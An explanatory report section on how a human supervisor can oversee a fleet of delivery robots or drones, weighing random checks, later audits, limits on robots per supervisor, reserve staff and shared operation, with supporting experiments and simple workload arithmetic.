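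Of these remedies, only random checks directly target decisions that robots never ask about. With fifteen robots, checking a tenth of the 29 unasked decisions an hour would take the supervisor about 3 minutes, at one minute per check. She is idle for about 9 minutes an hour, so she could do the checks from recordings when no requests are waiting. The sample must still include decisions from busy periods, when robots make the most decisions without asking.

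Random checks find faults that all the robots share sooner than faults in a single robot. If a fault in the common software made a fifth of the decisions the robots made without asking wrong, the supervisor would see a wrong decision about every hour and three quarters. If only one robot had the fault, it would take her about 26 hours on average to see one. Random checks might also keep her from trusting the robots too much, by showing her failures she would otherwise miss. The closest support is the 1993 experiment, in which people whose software varied in reliability caught more of its failures, but it didn't test random checks.

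Someone else can audit the supervisor's answers later, which takes none of her attention during the shift. In the tunnel experiment, the researchers simulated what would have happened with and without each intervention, and a fleet operator could replay a sample of decisions in the same way if the simulator is realistic enough. An audit is particularly useful for finding proposals the supervisor approved without checking. If 5% of robots' proposals are bad and she approves everything, a sample of 60 approvals has a 95% chance of containing at least one that she should have rejected. An auditor can review the sample in an hour at one minute per approval. The audit comes too late to correct those decisions, so it can't replace a second opinion before a dangerous action.

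Limiting the number of robots per supervisor helps with several of the failures at once, but it needs more staff. If thirty delivery robots share three supervisors instead of two, the response time falls from 3.6 to 2.4 minutes and the fleet's unasked decisions fall from 57 to 39 an hour, while wages rise by half. Most of the professional pilots in the drone study considered five drones realistic for real flights, and one described ten as "pushing it". The fall in the average number of inspection points per drone, from 38.2 with ten drones to 32.1 with fifteen, isn't good evidence of overload, because the fifteen drones together covered about 90% of the available points and had little left to do.

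The right limit also depends on how closely the supervisor is supposed to watch. NC State University (2026) describes a proposal to give remote operators of driverless cars more information and have them monitor the cars more closely, so they can anticipate problems. This could help with problems that vehicles don't report, but each operator could watch fewer vehicles. The researchers have not yet tested this or determined how many vehicles an operator could handle.

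Reserve staff are useful mainly in surges, when a limit chosen for normal conditions is too high. If a second person takes over seven of the fifteen robots in the surge, the response time falls from 6.5 minutes to roughly 3.5, and unasked decisions fall from 112 to about 60 an hour. This assumes the second person starts immediately and already understands what the robots are doing, which is unlikely if she has been working on something else.

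Two recent experiments examined how operators can share the work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, 20 people worked in pairs, with one person next to a nursing robot and the other at a remote screen. Software assigned each new failure using data on how each partner had handled earlier ones, and it spread the recovery work between them. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), eight pairs controlled a drone and a ground robot in a simulated nuclear power plant. A shared display helped partners keep track of each other's work, and sitting in the same room helped them manage their workload. A reserve operator who joins from home would not get the benefit of sharing a room.

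The supervisor may not feel relief as soon as she hands over some of her robots. In experiments on drone swarms, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* found that when the number of drones fell by a small amount, people's workload generally stayed the same or was even higher than with a constant number. The researchers call this a "workload residue" and describe the results as modest. If the same happens with delivery robots, an operator should call in the reserve as soon as requests begin to rise, because an overloaded supervisor may need time to recover even after handing over half her robots.
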